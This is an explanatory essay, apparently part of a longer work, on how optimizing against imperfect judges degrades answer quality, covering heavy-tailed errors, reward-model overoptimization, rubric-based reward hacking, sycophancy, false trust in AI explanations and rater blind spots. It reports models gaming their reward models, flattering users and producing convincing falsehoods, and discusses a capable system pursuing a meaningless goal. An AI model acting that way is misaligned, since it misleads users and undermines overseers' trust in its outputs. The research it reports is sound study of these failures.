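Suppose that quality and error are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they have the same distribution and add up to the score, each accounts for half of it on average. An answer that scores t therefore has an expected quality of t/2, so answers with higher scores are still better on average, even though part of a high score is luck.

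On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers would have a score of about 3.5 and a quality of about 1.8. A judge who made no errors would pick one with a quality of about 2.5.

This model also shows how a count can mislead. Among answers that score 4, 99.8% have a quality below 4. But their average quality is 2, which is better than about 98% of all answers, so choosing the highest-scoring answers is still the right policy.

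The outcome changes if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. In the right-hand column of this table, quality has the same distribution, but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are far more common than on a normal curve.

| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
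| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

If the judge's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a score of 10 almost always belongs to an ordinary answer that the judge has greatly overrated, because an error of 10 is far more likely than a quality of 10. A moderate score is therefore better evidence of quality than a very high one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. Roughly, a distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as selection gets stronger. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality, expected quality falls back to what it would average without selection.

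### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changes with stronger optimization against a reward model. Having humans judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human, and its scores defined true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, then optimized answers against the smaller models. As optimization increased, true quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

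They used both RLHF-style training and best-of-n (keeping the top-scoring of n answers). To compare amounts of selection, they measured how far it moves the probabilities of different answers away from the original model's. The measure is called KL divergence, and for best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm here is the natural one, so the units are nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Taking the best of 1,024 answers gives 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits, a little below the upper limit of 10 bits. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality from best-of-n closely followed

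gain = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the judge's errors pull it down. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted their later results for up to 60,000.

According to the formula, the gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is twice as large, or at four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 1,000 samples, it would take about 50 billion to lose the whole gain. That is far more than the number tested, and it suggests that over-optimization by best-of-n is gradual. Training can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does.

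Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data can help. If people have made M comparisons and selection may use K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further selection doesn't help and may do harm. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Experiments with newer models, which again used a large reward model in place of people, fitted this pattern well, even when about a third of the comparisons were wrong. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain.

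### Why quality falls

Independent normal errors can't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because with such errors, quality would never fall as the score rises. Heavy tails could explain them, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. When one of these models scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve.

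They suspect instead that errors depend on quality, and give an example in which the judge is right on average at every level of quality. Let quality follow a standard normal distribution. The judge makes no errors on answers with a quality above 1 or below −1, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those in between. Answers that score at least 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score at least 3 average only 0.34. Most of the high scorers are middling answers that the judge overrated. (At still higher scores the average eventually climbs towards 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.)

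The outcome in this example depends on how the judge's errors are distributed among the answers competing for the top scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also traces over-optimization to errors among high-scoring answers. Reward models that fail to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones misdirect training, even if they reliably reject bad ones. The paper proposes judging answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written by comparing strong, varied answers. Rubrics substantially reduced over-optimization in the paper's experiments.

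But rubrics have gaps too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met among criteria about what to avoid slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The study didn't show that the rubrics caused this, but it is what we would expect if answers gain points for including more and lose few for being wrong.

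### Reasons for optimism

RLHF usually starts with a model that is often right and would almost never write most of the convincing falsehoods that a counting argument includes. Training also usually penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities, which limits how far it can shift from imitating people towards maximizing their approval.

Being correct is also often the easiest way to win approval. A true answer agrees with whatever the judge checks, while a false one needs invented support that doesn't contradict itself. In the repaired reading experiment, for example, training for approval also raised accuracy once the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it.

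But this advantage disappears when a question is too hard for the model or the judge can't access the evidence. Making a wrong answer more persuasive may then take much less learning than finding the right one. And if judges make predictable mistakes, a model that repeats those mistakes earns more approval than one that corrects them.

The penalty for moving away from the original model may also help less than it seems. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. For a given divergence from the original model, true quality was about the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

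The penalty can fail altogether when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model gives one particular worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 1,000, while typical answers score around 0. If training raises the frequency of that answer to 1% and leaves the relative frequencies of the other answers unchanged, the average score rises by 10. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half that produced by choosing the better of two samples. A penalty weak enough to permit any useful training would hardly discourage this change.

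Kwa and colleagues searched for such answers automatically and found none. The highest-scoring text they found was only about two points above typical answers, and the language model was so unlikely to write it that exploiting it would have incurred a huge penalty. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Developers can rule out extreme scores by capping them, but a cap doesn't help if a falsehood and the truth both get the maximum score.

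### Models that exploit weak judges

There is now plenty of evidence that models learn to exploit the judges they train against. Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF describe a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. The Gemini model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic showed the same pattern.

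Flattery is a well-known example outside the laboratory. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research showing that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. That flattery was obvious enough for the company to act on, but flattery that people mistake for good advice would be harder to catch.

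AI explanations can make people worse at judging AI answers. In an experiment from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They accepted more answers when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Trust in wrong answers was especially high with one-sided explanations and lowest with explanations that gave points for and against. This fits the finding that debates helped people more than a single adviser did.

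A good track record can also make falsehoods more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people had short conversations with AI advisers that argued for true or false answers. Advisers that had been helpful before were more persuasive than those that had been unhelpful, but there was no sign that true claims were more persuasive than false ones. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest advantage for true claims.

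Trusting a source that is usually right is sensible, because its record is evidence of a high base rate of correct answers. But people who learn to trust it on easy questions may also trust it on hard ones, where the base rate is lower.

A model's internal activity might reveal falsehoods that its answers don't. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses this activity. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained by RLHF. There may have been nothing for the detector to find in the second model, if it had learned to write programs that tend to pass without representing internally which ones were wrong.

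### Where the judge has no information

Training answers to win human approval makes raters' blind spots matter more. A participant in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how raters discourage the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss, so an accidental misstatement can develop into something much more deceptive.

The other participant argued that an approximate judge is safe if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in some situations. For example, theme park visitors might spend 95% of their time queueing, but queues might make up only 30% of what they remember. A park that maximized ratings given afterwards could therefore be quite unpleasant to visit.

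The first participant replied that a trillion varied examples might be enough to specify every aspect of happiness that people care about. Another participant answered that a model could learn an excellent concept of happiness from such examples and still not pursue it. Training that rewards high ratings might instead teach the model to pursue the ratings.

The harm a blind spot does also depends on what it contains. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, answers that nobody has compared are of average quality, so selecting among them wastes effort but does no damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much more pessimistic assumption about AI systems that earn rewards for outcomes in the world. In their model, a highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary objective does far worse than one that acts at random. A robot acting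 at random would probably do little harm because it would just fall over, but a superintelligent one could rearrange the world to suit a meaningless goal.

Under their conditions, making a fixed objective safe for such a system would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid disaster and still produce valuable outcomes. This result resembles the counting argument because it assumes that the vast majority of possible outcomes are nearly worthless. But it also assumes a system that can bring about outcomes that are very unlikely by chance.

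Best-of-n with a few hundred samples can only choose among answers that the original model already writes fairly often. Long training on the results of actions could take a system much further from anything its evaluators have seen.
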